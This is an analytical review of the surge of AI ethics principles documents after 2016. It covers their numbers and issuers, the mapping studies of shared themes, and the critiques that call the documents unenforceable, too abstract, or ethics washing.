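# Principle proliferation: the surge of AI ethics guidelines after 2016

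## What is principle proliferation, and why did it begin around 2016?

Principle proliferation is the problem of having too many overlapping or conflicting sets of ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI). From 2016 on, companies, governments, professional bodies and campaign groups published hundreds of documents on how people should build and use AI. They range from a few lines to book length. Almost none have legal force, and many name the same few values, such as fairness, privacy and transparency. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) named the problem when publication was near its peak. Other researchers collected and compared the documents, critics dismissed many of them as public relations, and legislators later turned part of their content into law.

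### What counts as a principles document

A principles document is a published statement of how people ought to develop, use and govern AI in general. Issuers also called these documents guidelines, tenets, charters, declarations or codes. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020), a comparison of 36 prominent documents published by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, uses essentially this definition. It excludes rules for a single application, such as facial recognition, and texts that only describe the technology. Some researchers count national AI strategies that contain a chapter on ethics and others do not, which is one reason their totals differ so much.

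Almost all of these documents are soft law. Gary Marchant's *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* defines soft law as instruments that set substantive expectations which government cannot directly enforce. The category also includes private standards, professional codes of conduct and certification programmes. Of the 200 documents classified in *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024), 98% contained non-binding guidelines and 4.5% contained binding rules (a few contained both).

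The short list of principles has a model in medicine. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress organised medical ethics around beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no harm), autonomy (respecting people's own decisions) and justice, an approach called principlism. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) points out that Beauchamp and Childress expect people to decide cases by specifying what each principle requires in the situation and balancing principles that conflict. Floridi and Cowls thought the model a natural fit for AI because bioethics also deals with new kinds of agents, patients and environments. Most AI ethics documents are principlist only in the looser sense that they base their recommendations on a list of principles, though not always the medical four.

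The guidelines vary enormously in length. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, counted the words in 21 well-known examples. The median was 4,488. Microsoft's principles had 75 words, the OpenAI Charter 441, Google's principles 882, the recommendation of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) 3,249, and the guidelines of the European Commission's expert group 16,546. The longest was *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' association IEEE. Its 2016 draft had 40,915 words, and the 2019 edition had 108,092, more than 1,400 times as many as Microsoft's principles.

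A longer text does not necessarily cover more issues. The Asilomar AI Principles, a list that grew out of a 2017 conference, use 646 words to touch on 12 of the issues Hagendorff looked for, while the Commission's expert group touched on nine in about 25 times the space. The extra length is mostly elaboration. Very short lists are not typical, either. Gornet, Delarue and colleagues assembled 436 documents for *Mapping AI Ethics* and found that roughly a fifth were longer than 10,000 words.

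### Where the term came from

Whittlestone and colleagues already wrote of "a proliferation of principles for AI ethics" in a January 2019 paper for a conference in Honolulu. That summer, in the first volume of the *Harvard Data Science Review*, Floridi and Cowls used much the same phrase to name a problem. They argued that the many sets of principles are either alike, which makes the extra ones redundant, or different in substance, which causes confusion about what ethical AI is. In both cases, lawmakers and standards bodies may lose time working through them all. The worst outcome, in their view, would be a "market for principles", in which organisations pick the set that appeals to them most.

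Redundancy among AI ethics guidelines is a less serious fault than it sounds. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed 84 documents and found that 24 addressed the issuer's own staff, members or sphere of activity. Two companies may have identical internal codes, but each still needs one that binds its own people. The problem is more serious for the 27 documents that addressed several groups at once, because those compete to serve as general guidance.

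The worry about a market for principles depends on the documents being different. If one list demands an outside audit and another asks only for openness, a company may gain a good deal by citing the easier one, and can do so in good conscience. How serious the problem is therefore depends on how far the documents agree beyond their headings. Floridi and Cowls were fairly optimistic about this. They took six prominent sets, with 47 principles between them, and reduced them to five: the four principles of medical ethics plus explicability, which combines understanding how a system works with knowing who is accountable for it.

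The label stuck. *POLARIS* (2024), a framework for developers of trustworthy AI, still has a section under the heading "AI Principles proliferation".

### The surge in dates and numbers

In 2011 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder of research, published a forerunner, a set of principles for robotics. The run of AI documents began about five years later. In September 2016 several large technology companies launched the Partnership on AI, an association that now also includes academics and civil-society groups, with a list of tenets for its members. (Some studies date the tenets to 2018.) The Obama administration published a report on the future of AI, also in 2016.

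In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, held the Asilomar conference in California, and several thousand AI researchers and others later signed the resulting principles. The Association for Computing Machinery issued seven principles on algorithmic transparency around the same time, and the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence followed with its own guidelines in February. The Université de Montréal presented a draft declaration in November, and the IEEE released the second version of its treatise, with contributions from 250 people, in December.

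In March 2018, a European Commission advisory group on ethics published its principles. A committee of the British House of Lords proposed five more in April, and Google announced its own in June. SAP and OpenAI also issued theirs that year. Jessica Fjeld, who was collecting the documents, recalled in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* that in early 2018 a new set seemed to arrive "every other day".

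Intergovernmental and state-backed bodies took over the lead in issuing guidelines in 2019. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April. The OECD's recommendation and the Beijing AI Principles, which were backed by China's science ministry, came out in May. UNESCO's Recommendation followed in 2021, according to *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026).

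Several teams have counted the documents, including Jobin and colleagues and Corrêa and colleagues. *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020) covers 88. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, had the broadest scope, covering AI soft law of every kind.

| Count | Documents | When they appeared | Largest groups of issuers |
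|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 88% after 2016 | companies 19, government agencies 18 |
| Schiff and colleagues | 88 | all between 2016 and July 2019, by design | public sector 50, private sector 20, non-governmental organisations 18 |
| Brookings | 634 | about 90% in 2017–2019, from a search covering 2001–2019 | public sector 36%, alliances of government, companies and non-profits 21% |
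| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 61 in 2018; 129 in 2017–2019 | governments and companies, 48% together |

The counts show similar timing but differ on which sector issued the most documents. Jobin and colleagues found companies and government agencies almost level, while Schiff and colleagues attributed more than half to the public sector. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions. Schiff and colleagues included many national policy strategies that discuss ethics among other things, and they put intergovernmental bodies in the public sector, where Jobin and colleagues list them separately. On either count, the common view that companies drove the surge is at least half wrong. The documents did come mainly from rich countries. The United States and Britain issued 34 of the 84 that Jobin and colleagues counted, and no African or South American country issued any on its own.

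It is harder to say whether the flow has slowed since. Corrêa and colleagues found a clear peak in 2018, with only 71 of their 200 documents falling outside 2017 to 2019. But they started from two existing repositories, so an apparent drop in publication could simply mean that the repositories' keepers collected fewer documents that year. Gornet and colleagues, writing in 2024, kept only documents that an earlier study had cited, so recent texts had little chance of being included. Neither count gives reliable yearly figures after 2022.

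A peak around 2018 is well supported, but nobody has properly measured how steeply publication fell afterwards, though there is some indirect evidence. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) analyses 13 instruments, most of them still soft law, that the European Union, the OECD, the United Nations and similar bodies published between January 2018 and August 2025. International bodies evidently kept publishing, but a hand-picked set of 13 cannot show a rate. The vocabulary may also have changed. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) tracks words on OpenAI's website and finds that "safety" and "risk" peaked in 2023–2024, while "ethics" never exceeded seven mentions in a year. That is one company, but if others also changed their language, a search for "AI ethics guidelines" would miss some of their recent publications.

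### Why then, and why principles?

Rapid technical progress is the least controversial part of the explanation. Corrêa and colleagues start from 2012, when a deep neural network (a program that learns its own rules from large amounts of data) won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Machines then beat the best human players of the board game Go, and companies used similar systems in sensitive areas with little theory to explain why they succeeded. This accounts for growing concern over the decade, but it explains a jump between 2016 and 2018 less well, unless deployment lagged research by several years, which is plausible.

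Public scandals seem to fit the dates better, and Corrêa and colleagues mention three. In 2016 the journalist Julia Angwin and colleagues examined COMPAS, software that scores how likely American defendants are to reoffend. They reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have been labelled higher risk. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The same year the public learned that Cambridge Analytica had used personal data without consent to target political advertising.

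This is an untested conjecture. Corrêa and colleagues call such consequences "a possible source" of the boom, but they do not check, for example, whether the organisations closest to a scandal published sooner than the rest. The Partnership on AI, the Asilomar signatories, the IEEE and the Montreal group had all published something by the end of 2017, before the Uber crash and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, so those two events cannot have started the surge, though they may well have added to it. COMPAS came early enough that it could have helped start the surge, but that scandal was about American courts, and some further link would be needed to explain why Japanese computer scientists published guidelines nine months later.

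Neither progress nor scandal explains why the response took the form of principles. One reason is that principles are easier to produce than laws. Legislation takes years, whereas any organisation can write soft law, revise it at will and apply it across borders, as Gutierrez and Marchant point out. Governments also set up expert committees to draft such texts, and committees given that task usually produce some. Jobin and colleagues list examples at the European Commission, the OECD and the House of Lords, and in Singapore.

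Schiff and colleagues proposed six motives for issuing AI ethics documents, grouped in three pairs. The first pair concerns goals, since an issuer may want to benefit society or to gain an economic or political advantage. China's development plan, for example, calls AI "the new focus of international competition". The second pair concerns the audience. Some documents serve to plan change inside the organisation, and others to influence the world outside it, for instance by persuading legislators to delay regulation. Schiff and colleagues cite a Microsoft book that recommends giving everyone "sufficient time to identify and articulate key principles" before regulation. The third pair concerns appearances, since an issuer may want to look responsible or to look like a leader. Looking responsible without acting responsibly is one version of what critics call ethics washing.

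The pairs are independent, so a single document can serve several motives. A ministry might sincerely want to reduce harm, hope to attract investment, and enjoy being among the first to publish. This makes the typology hard to refute and hard to use as an explanation. Schiff and colleagues admit that they had no systematic method for inferring issuers' actual motives.

Still, unlike the other motives, the wish to look like a leader spreads from one issuer to another. The national strategies of Australia, India, Mexico, Tunisia and New Zealand all cite those of other countries. India's planners listed the governments that had already published and concluded that "it is important for India to take the plunge", and Mexico's took pride in being the first in Latin America to join "this elite club". Where issuers think like this, each new document puts more pressure on the rest to publish, and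 the number of documents can rise steeply even without a new scandal.

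## How far do the documents agree?

The documents agree fairly well on which topics belong in a list of AI principles, but much less on what each principle requires. Jessica Fjeld told the Berkman Klein Center that the recurring vocabulary was easy to recognise, but that it was hard to tell how similar the texts were without "some kind of yardstick". Several teams carried out mapping studies at about the same time to measure the similarity. They collected documents, labelled passages by theme (called coding) and counted how many documents contained each theme. Their main results are similar, but the exact figures depend heavily on which documents a team collected and what it filed under each label.

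### Eleven themes in 84 documents

Nobody kept a central register of AI guidelines, so Jobin and colleagues had to search for them. They began with four web pages that collected links to such documents. These led to 68 records, of which 27 remained after the team discarded duplicates and ineligible texts. Next they entered six phrases into Google, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI". The first 30 results for each phrase yielded 13 new documents, and the results down to the 200th yielded another 15. References in the documents already collected led to 17 more. The last 12 were recent publications found during the analysis. The team stopped on 23 April 2019, the month before the OECD published its recommendation.

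One researcher then read everything and tagged each relevant passage without a fixed list of themes, which produced 3,457 tags. Of these, 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers used the ethics literature to sort the tags into 13 broader categories, then merged two of these into others, leaving 11. The categories are broad. Transparency, for example, includes explainability and disclosure, but also "communication" and "showing".

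| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 71% |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% |
| Beneficence | 41 | 49% |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% |
| Trust | 28 | 33% |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% |

No principle appears in all 84 documents. Five appear in more than half, which Jobin and colleagues described as an emerging global convergence. The cut-off at one half is arbitrary, though, and beneficence missed it by only two documents.

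### Other samples, similar lists

Fjeld and colleagues chose a varied set of 36 prominent documents so that readers could compare different kinds of issuer. They identified 47 principles and grouped them into eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in every document, privacy and accountability each in 97%, and transparency and explainability in 94%. Safety and security appeared in 81% and professional responsibility in 78%. Even the least common themes, human control of technology and the promotion of human values, each appeared in 69%.

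The later documents in this sample tend to cover all eight themes. That could mean opinion was converging, or simply that later drafters had read the earlier lists and did not want to leave anything out.

Floridi and Cowls (2019) sorted principles into five groups instead of counting themes. They selected six sets that were recent, concerned AI's effect on society as a whole, and came from reputable organisations with at least national scope. The sets contained 47 principles in total, which matches Fjeld's figure only by coincidence. They placed the Montreal declaration's "well-being" and the House of Lords' "common good" under beneficence, and privacy and warnings about misuse under non-maleficence. They added explicability to the four medical principles because all six sets called for it in some form. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues had already derived this framework from the same six documents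 in *AI4People* (2018), as a basis for 20 policy recommendations.

All 47 principles fit under the five headings, but this is weak evidence of agreement because almost any ethical demand can go under doing good, avoiding harm, respecting choice, being fair or being open to scrutiny. The contents of the individual documents are more informative. Privacy was a principle in five of the six documents and autonomy in four, while only the European Commission's ethics advisers defended solidarity. Floridi and Cowls also noticed that the documents leave unclear whether the duty to do no harm falls on the people who develop AI or on the technology itself.

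Corrêa and colleagues ran the largest check, using 200 documents from 37 countries. Ten researchers divided the documents among themselves, and one person reviewed all their results. A principle received its own category if it appeared more than ten times and did not fit an existing one. This produced 17 principles, including several that Jobin and colleagues had not separated out, such as labour rights, children's rights and truthfulness. The top five were still familiar: transparency, reliability (which includes safety and security), fairness, privacy and accountability. The study shows that the common themes remain common when a sample includes less famous documents, but it does not independently confirm the earlier studies, because many of the 200 documents also appear in them.

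Within the larger sample, emphasis varied by type of organization and over time. Governments most often named transparency (89.5% of their documents), companies reliability (87.5%) and civil-society groups fairness (88.2%). Transparency was not among the ten most common principles in 2014, but it was the most common in 2018.

### Why privacy appears in 56% or 97% of documents

These figures depend heavily on method, as the results for privacy show. In the preprint of his comparison, Hagendorff found privacy in 17 of 21 guidelines, a share between those reported by Jobin and Fjeld.

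| Study | Selection | What counts as privacy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 documents from a broad search | mentions of privacy or of personal or private information | 56% |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 documents from a broad search | also related ideas, such as informed consent and collecting less data | about 69% |
| Hagendorff | 21 well-known guidelines | at least a paragraph on the subject, except in very short lists | 81% |
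| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 prominent documents | also consent and control over the use of data | 97% |

Part of the gap comes from how the studies categorized principles. Jobin and colleagues filed "consent" under freedom and autonomy, whereas Fjeld and colleagues filed it under privacy. A guideline that forbade companies to use customers' records without consent, but made no other reference to privacy, could therefore count toward autonomy in one study and privacy in the other.

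Sampling probably matters more than definitions. Corrêa's definition of privacy is broad, like Fjeld's, but their results are 28 percentage points apart. Corrêa and Jobin defined privacy differently, but both searched widely, and their results differ by only 13 points. The comparison is rough because Corrêa also searched for documents on data ethics, where privacy is bound to come up. But Hagendorff's figures also support the sampling explanation. His strict rule for counting an issue should have lowered the total, but he still found privacy in four-fifths of his guidelines.

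A simple reason why well-known documents would score higher is that they tend to be broader in scope. Hagendorff looked for guidelines that covered AI ethics comprehensively, and Fjeld and colleagues left out texts about a single application. Jobin and colleagues kept specialised texts, such as a German report on automated driving, and included the very short OpenAI Charter, which does not discuss privacy. A document with a narrow purpose can omit privacy even if its authors think it important. Measuring the two effects properly would require coding the same documents under both schemes.

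### The same words with different meanings

A theme count shows whether a word or idea is present, but not what the issuer means by it. Jobin and colleagues found that documents naming the same principle differed on how to interpret it, why it matters, whom it concerns and how to put it into practice. Corrêa and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of definitions.

Their first pair concerns transparency. The *ARCC* framework calls for audits of algorithms and for a right to know a system's purpose, function, limitations and impact. *A practical guide to Responsible Artificial Intelligence* says that people must be able to "look under the hood", with explanations adapted to regulators, data scientists and consumers. It mentions neither audits nor rights. A company that explained its system well to each of these groups but never allowed an audit would largely meet the second definition and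 fail the first. Yet both documents count as support for transparency, which is what makes a "market for principles" worrying.

The second pair concerns human-centredness. *Mirror, Mirror* says developers should use people's data in ways those people determine, and create technology that benefits them. IBM's *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* tells designers to keep the norms and values of "your user group" in mind. The users of software for choosing tenants, for example, are landlords, so a design that suited them and treated applicants badly might satisfy IBM's wording but would hardly satisfy that of *Mirror, Mirror*.

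Documents that share a theme sometimes contradict each other, so counting themes can overstate their agreement. The software company Sage suggests holding AI itself accountable, while the British robotics principles of 2011 and the union federation UNI Global reserve ultimate responsibility for humans. IBM considers public trust essential for AI to fulfil its potential, while a French report on robotics research warns against trusting AI too much.

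Some variation is harmless, since a hospital and a bank may need different kinds of explanation. But the differences also follow the issuers' interests. Jobin and colleagues found that data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Companies also tended to write about AI's benefits to customers, whereas other issuers wrote about benefits to humanity or "all sentient creatures". This pattern is what one would expect if companies chose the definitions that burden them least, but it does not prove that they do.

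Even with shared definitions, organisations that endorse the same principles could make opposite decisions, because principles can conflict. A developer may need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias against a minority, while members of that minority may want more control over their personal data. Most of the documents endorse both fairness and privacy, but Jobin and colleagues found it unclear which principles should take priority. They also found that some issuers want to avoid harm at all costs, while others accept some harm if the benefits outweigh it.

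### Copied texts and missing countries

The totals also include documents that are not independent of each other. The AI principles of the G20, a group of major economies, are identical to the OECD's, yet Fjeld and colleagues count both. One duplicate hardly changes a percentage in a sample of 36, but the other samples contain more overlap. Jobin's 84 documents include all six sets of principles that Floridi and Cowls combined, as well as the 2018 synthesis of those six by Floridi and colleagues. Five of the 21 guidelines in Hagendorff's sample come from two organisations. Three are annual reports from the AI Now Institute, a research group, and two are editions of the IEEE's treatise.

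The counts therefore measure how far a vocabulary has spread, not how many groups arrived at it independently. Groups can still agree with the principles they copy. When the G20 adopted the OECD's text, governments outside the OECD, including China's, backed it too.

The claim that this agreement is global is harder to defend. Jobin and colleagues accepted only documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and their sample included none from Africa or South America. Corrêa and colleagues more than doubled the sample and added Spanish and Portuguese, but this did little to broaden the geographic coverage. South America, Africa and Oceania together supplied less than 4.5% of the documents. One document came from Africa, one from India and 11 from China.

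These places may still have debated AI. Corrêa and colleagues cite a review by Kiemde and Kora, who found data protection and privacy laws in 17 of the African Union's 55 member states and an AI strategy in Mauritius. A search for ethics guidelines misses much of this activity. But the mapping studies still cannot show whether people in these countries would choose the same principles. They document a convergence among institutions in richer countries and the international bodies those countries belong to.

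*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on the public's priorities, with 829 participants in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Their choices showed how much they valued each of Jobin's 11 principles in medical, financial and educational AI. Overall, they cared most about privacy, fairness and transparency, and less about sustainability and solidarity, which is close to the order in the documents. But preferences varied by country and application. The largest group, 47% of participants, showed no specific preference except for responsibility. The experiment could not show whether people wanted a principle that was not on the list.

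### What the documents leave out

Sustainability, dignity and solidarity are at the bottom of Jobin's table, but a low count can again depend on the label. Hagendorff grouped sustainability with well-being and the common good, and found that category in 15 of 21 guidelines. He counted separately the resources and labour that AI itself consumes, such as energy, mining and low-paid work labelling data, and found that only AI Now's 2018 report discussed them.

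Other subjects were nearly as rare. Two guidelines discussed whistleblower protection, and two discussed cultural differences in how people should design AI. Hagendorff found that only the Montreal declaration addressed democratic control of AI systems. Hardly any guideline dealt with political abuse, such as automated propaganda and election fraud, and none discussed how corporate funding influences university research.

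Fairness and privacy were among the most common themes, and Hagendorff's explanation is that issuers prefer problems with technical fixes. Engineers already had tools for reducing bias and protecting data. Corrêa and colleagues suggest something similar about the popularity of transparency. The idea is plausible, but Hagendorff's own table does not fit it very well. Explainability, an active field of technical research, appears in 10 guidelines, while the common good or related aims, which have no technical fix, appear in 15. Existing law may explain as much of the pattern, since many countries already had rules on discrimination and personal data that drafters could borrow from.

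Hagendorff also claims that none of the guidelines discusses existential threats or a malevolent artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with broad, human-like abilities that turns against people. This goes too far. His sample includes the Asilomar principles, which, according to Floridi and Cowls, warn against recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly makes itself more capable. That scenario is central to many arguments about existential risk. Hagendorff disregarded isolated mentions, except in guidelines so short that they consist of nothing else. The Asilomar list is among the shortest in his sample, so the warning should have counted under his own rule.

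The evidence supports a weaker claim, that the documents seldom concentrate on such risks. Corrêa and colleagues classified only three of their 200 documents as mainly about long-term problems, such as superintelligent or misaligned AI. Another 52% covered both short-term and long-term problems, but that category also includes job losses, environmental damage and interference in elections, so it does not show how many issuers had considered losing control of AI.

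## Why did critics call the documents toothless, and were they right?

Critics called the documents toothless because an organisation that ignores one seldom faces any penalty. They also objected that AI lacks the institutions that make ethical principles work in medicine, that the principles are too abstract to settle hard cases, and that companies and governments used them to put off legislation. The critics were right that almost nothing enforced the documents and that most gave developers little practical help. They had less evidence that the documents kept laws from passing.

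### Nobody enforces them

Hagendorff sees weak enforcement as a problem with ethics in general. A company that breaks its own principles may get bad publicity, and a professional association may expel a member, but both threats are weak. He cites the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who compared ethics to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aeroplane.

The figures from Corrêa and colleagues support him, since almost all of their 200 documents are non-binding. Part of the imbalance is unavoidable, because only governments can make law and they issued just 24% of the documents. But even governments proposed binding rules in only 18.7% of their documents, or nine of 48, and six of those nine came from Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom.

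These percentages describe a type of document, not the state of the law. The team searched for terms such as "guidelines", "principles" and "code of conduct", so it was likely to find texts without legal force.

Defenders reply that principles are an early stage of regulation. Fjeld and colleagues concluded that principles gain real force only as part of a stricter system of governance. Seger, whom Corrêa and colleagues cite, considers them a useful starting point for discussing rules, and Whittlestone and colleagues agree. The timing fits this view, since the number of AI-related bills that became law rose from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021, according to the AI Index, an annual report on the field. But the same scandals and technical advances could have prompted both the guidelines and the laws. Defenders also concede the critics' main point when they call principles a starting point, because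 a starting point is useful only if further steps follow.

### Does a code of ethics change what developers do?

A document without sanctions could still work by persuasion. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which is meant as a basis for ethical decisions. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States, all with at least five years' experience.

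Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short descriptions of dilemmas and, for each, chose between two actions or answered "unsure". Seven came from problems that programmers had posted on an online forum, on subjects such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. The other four came from an earlier study of business students.

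Seeing the code made no significant difference to responses on any vignette, among either students or professionals. Leaving out two students who had barely looked at the code did not change this result. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner whenever it detected an official test. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code would have written the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

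Hagendorff concludes from this that the effectiveness of ethical codes is "almost zero", but the data can't support so strong a claim. With about 50 professionals in each group, a rough calculation suggests that the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 25 to 30 percentage points. The largest gap among the professionals was in a case about intellectual property, where 71% of those with the code and 50% of those without it chose the same option. With so many comparisons, a gap of that size can easily arise by chance, but the experiment could also have missed a real, moderate effect.

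The design limits the conclusion in other ways. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested only what the ACM code added to a general appeal to ethics. Participants said which of two actions they would take in hypothetical situations. They saw the code once, briefly, and it was a general code for computing professionals, not a set of AI principles. The study is good evidence that a quick look at a code adds little, but it is only weak evidence about the effect of working under one for years.

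Research in other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) cites a meta-analysis that helps explain the difference. It found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes did have an effect where organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them. The meta-analysis supports the critics better than the ACM experiment does, because it links the weakness of codes to a lack of enforcement.

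In the same experiment, none of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal was willing to write the cheating software, while some of the other students were. A memorable example may work better than a general rule. But the researchers did not assign anyone to hear about the scandal, and students who follow such news may be more cautious anyway.

More recent work has not settled the matter. Carroll and colleagues cite surveys from 2022 to 2024 in which AI developers generally understood at least some of the ethical implications of their work but felt pressure to put performance and innovation first. They also write that there is little evidence that guidelines have changed how people design AI, but this claim rests largely on Hagendorff and Mittelstadt, so it is not new evidence. The surveys suggest that ignorance of the principles is not the main obstacle, which would also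 explain why showing people a code achieves so little.

### What medicine has and AI lacks

Many drafters modelled their lists on medical ethics. Mittelstadt argues that principles work in medicine because of four features that AI development lacks. Seven years later, AI development has changed noticeably on two of them.

Doctors share the basic aim of promoting their patients' health and have a fiduciary duty to put their patients' interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. Their companies' main fiduciary duty is to shareholders, and the person a system assesses, such as an applicant for insurance, may not be the one paying for it. Mittelstadt admits that hospitals also have budgets and that private companies develop many new treatments, but points out that strict regulation limits how far they can put profit ahead of patients. If anything, the gap between the two fields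 has widened since 2019, because, as Carroll and colleagues note, corporations now dominate AI, which used to be mainly a university research subject.

Medicine also has a long professional history, in which scandals have produced better rules. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to the Belmont Report of 1978. The American Medical Association's code dates from 1847 and has grown into a detailed account of good practice. The ACM and IEEE codes are short and theoretical by comparison. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never see the people their decisions affect, which makes it harder to learn from mistakes.

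AI has now had its own scandals, but training has not kept up. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) examined the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI and found that educational tools were the least common type.

Seger's defence of principles offers a reply to this part of the argument. A professional culture has to start somewhere, and broad principles can help to create it. In medicine, the principle of respecting patients' autonomy helped to change the attitude that "doctor knows best". A doctor who believes in that principle will also take more care over the legal requirement of informed consent than one who merely wants a signature. The ACM experiment does not count against this idea, because a culture would not be expected to change in the time it takes to complete one questionnaire. But Seger accepts that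 posting principles on a wall is not enough, and wants binding rules as well.

Methods for turning principles into practice have changed the most. Medicine has ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents that translate broad values into everyday decisions. In 2019, Mittelstadt found nothing comparable in AI. Methods for building values into technology existed, but researchers had mostly tried them in universities. By July 2025 the OECD catalogue listed 938 tools, including checklists, training courses, software that measures bias, and 24 trust marks, which certify that a system meets certain criteria.

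Papademas and colleagues found many tools for transparency, fairness and robustness but few for explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. The trust marks mostly cover testing and operating a finished system, by which point a flaw in the original data may be expensive to correct. The catalogue also shows only that the tools exist, not how many developers use them or whether they work. AI now has many methods, but few can be called proven in the way medicine's can.

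Accountability has changed too, mainly through legislation. A negligent doctor can lose their licence and be sued by the patient, whereas a programmer expelled by the ACM can keep programming. Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with products such as facial recognition for the police. The European Union instead passed the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU: Council & Parliament agree to water down AI Act* reports that negotiators have since reached a provisional deal to weaken and delay it. The Act regulates companies and does not create a licensed profession, but it still meets part of Mittelstadt's demand, which was also to shift attention from the failings of individual developers to those of organisations.

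### Too abstract to settle a conflict

Almost everyone can agree that AI should benefit humanity because, as Whittlestone and colleagues argue, the phrase commits them to hardly anything. Their example of a more useful principle is a pledge by companies not to develop autonomous weapons. It gives clear guidance, and outsiders can hold a company to it. But it concerns only one sector and many people disagree with it, so a principle needs some vagueness to win wide agreement.

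Even a clear principle can conflict with another. The House of Lords committee declared it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues responded that some programs diagnose some illnesses more accurately than doctors but cannot necessarily explain their diagnoses. If the committee's rule were applied strictly, hospitals would have to give up programs that might save lives. Some patients would surely accept an unexplained diagnosis if it were reliable enough.

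Whittlestone and colleagues suggest that researchers should study such tensions directly. Some are true moral trade-offs, in which more of one value always means less of another, while others exist only because of the limits of current technology. Researchers have responded to the conflict between accuracy and explanation, for instance, by working on systems that offer more of both. Studying many cases could also show where groups understand a value differently, and where nobody yet knows enough about AI's effects to decide. Standards and laws could then draw on these findings.

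*A Rossian Method for Applying Principles in AI* (Andes, Lau and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, offers a procedure for deciding individual cases. It draws on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who also influenced medical ethics. Each principle counts as a duty unless a weightier one overrides it. When two conflict, people reflect on the case and follow the duty that seems stronger. The paper's example is a proposal for street lamps that record sound and recognise faces. The lamps could help the police solve crimes, but passers-by would not have consented. Andes and colleagues judge that autonomy outweighs the benefit and conclude that installing the lamps is wrong.

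The method gives people a way to conduct the argument but cannot guarantee an answer. Residents of a street with frequent shootings might consider the same two duties and want the lamps. Andes and colleagues accept that such disagreements may never go away, and claim only that the method narrows them. This modest gain is still more than a bare list of principles provides.

The documents gave engineers even less help. Of the 21 guidelines that Hagendorff compared, only the European Commission's guidelines and a report on malicious uses of AI contain technical explanations, and both contain few. He wanted ethicists to work at a more detailed level, and praised a proposal for standard datasheets that record how people collected a set of training data and its intended use. He is right that such work is more useful to a developer than another call for fairness. That doesn't mean every guideline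 should contain it, since technical instructions from 2019 would have aged badly.

### Ethics in place of law

The most serious accusation is that the documents did harm by taking the place of legislation. Wagner (2018) argues in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* that companies and governments often treat ethics as an easy alternative to regulation, which puts fundamental rights at risk. Hagendorff similarly thinks industry guidelines serve to persuade legislators that companies can govern themselves. Critics call this "ethics washing", a term they also use for empty attempts to look responsible.

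Wagner's example, quoted in DataEthics' *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation*, comes from a 2018 conference where a member of the ethics team at DeepMind, Google's AI company, kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. Yet DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people from the Royal Free hospital trust without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for this. Whittlestone and colleagues use DeepMind's work with the same trust to illustrate a tension between patients' privacy and the early diagnosis of kidney injury. Both descriptions are fair, but calling the case a tension can make a breach of existing law look like an open ethical question.

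Floridi, the co-author of the five-principle framework, distinguished several kinds of misconduct in 2019.

| Risk | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics shopping | Choosing or adapting principles to justify existing behaviour | Citing whichever published set fits a company's current products |
| Ethics bluewashing | Making misleading claims or taking superficial measures to look more ethical | Setting up an advisory group without power |
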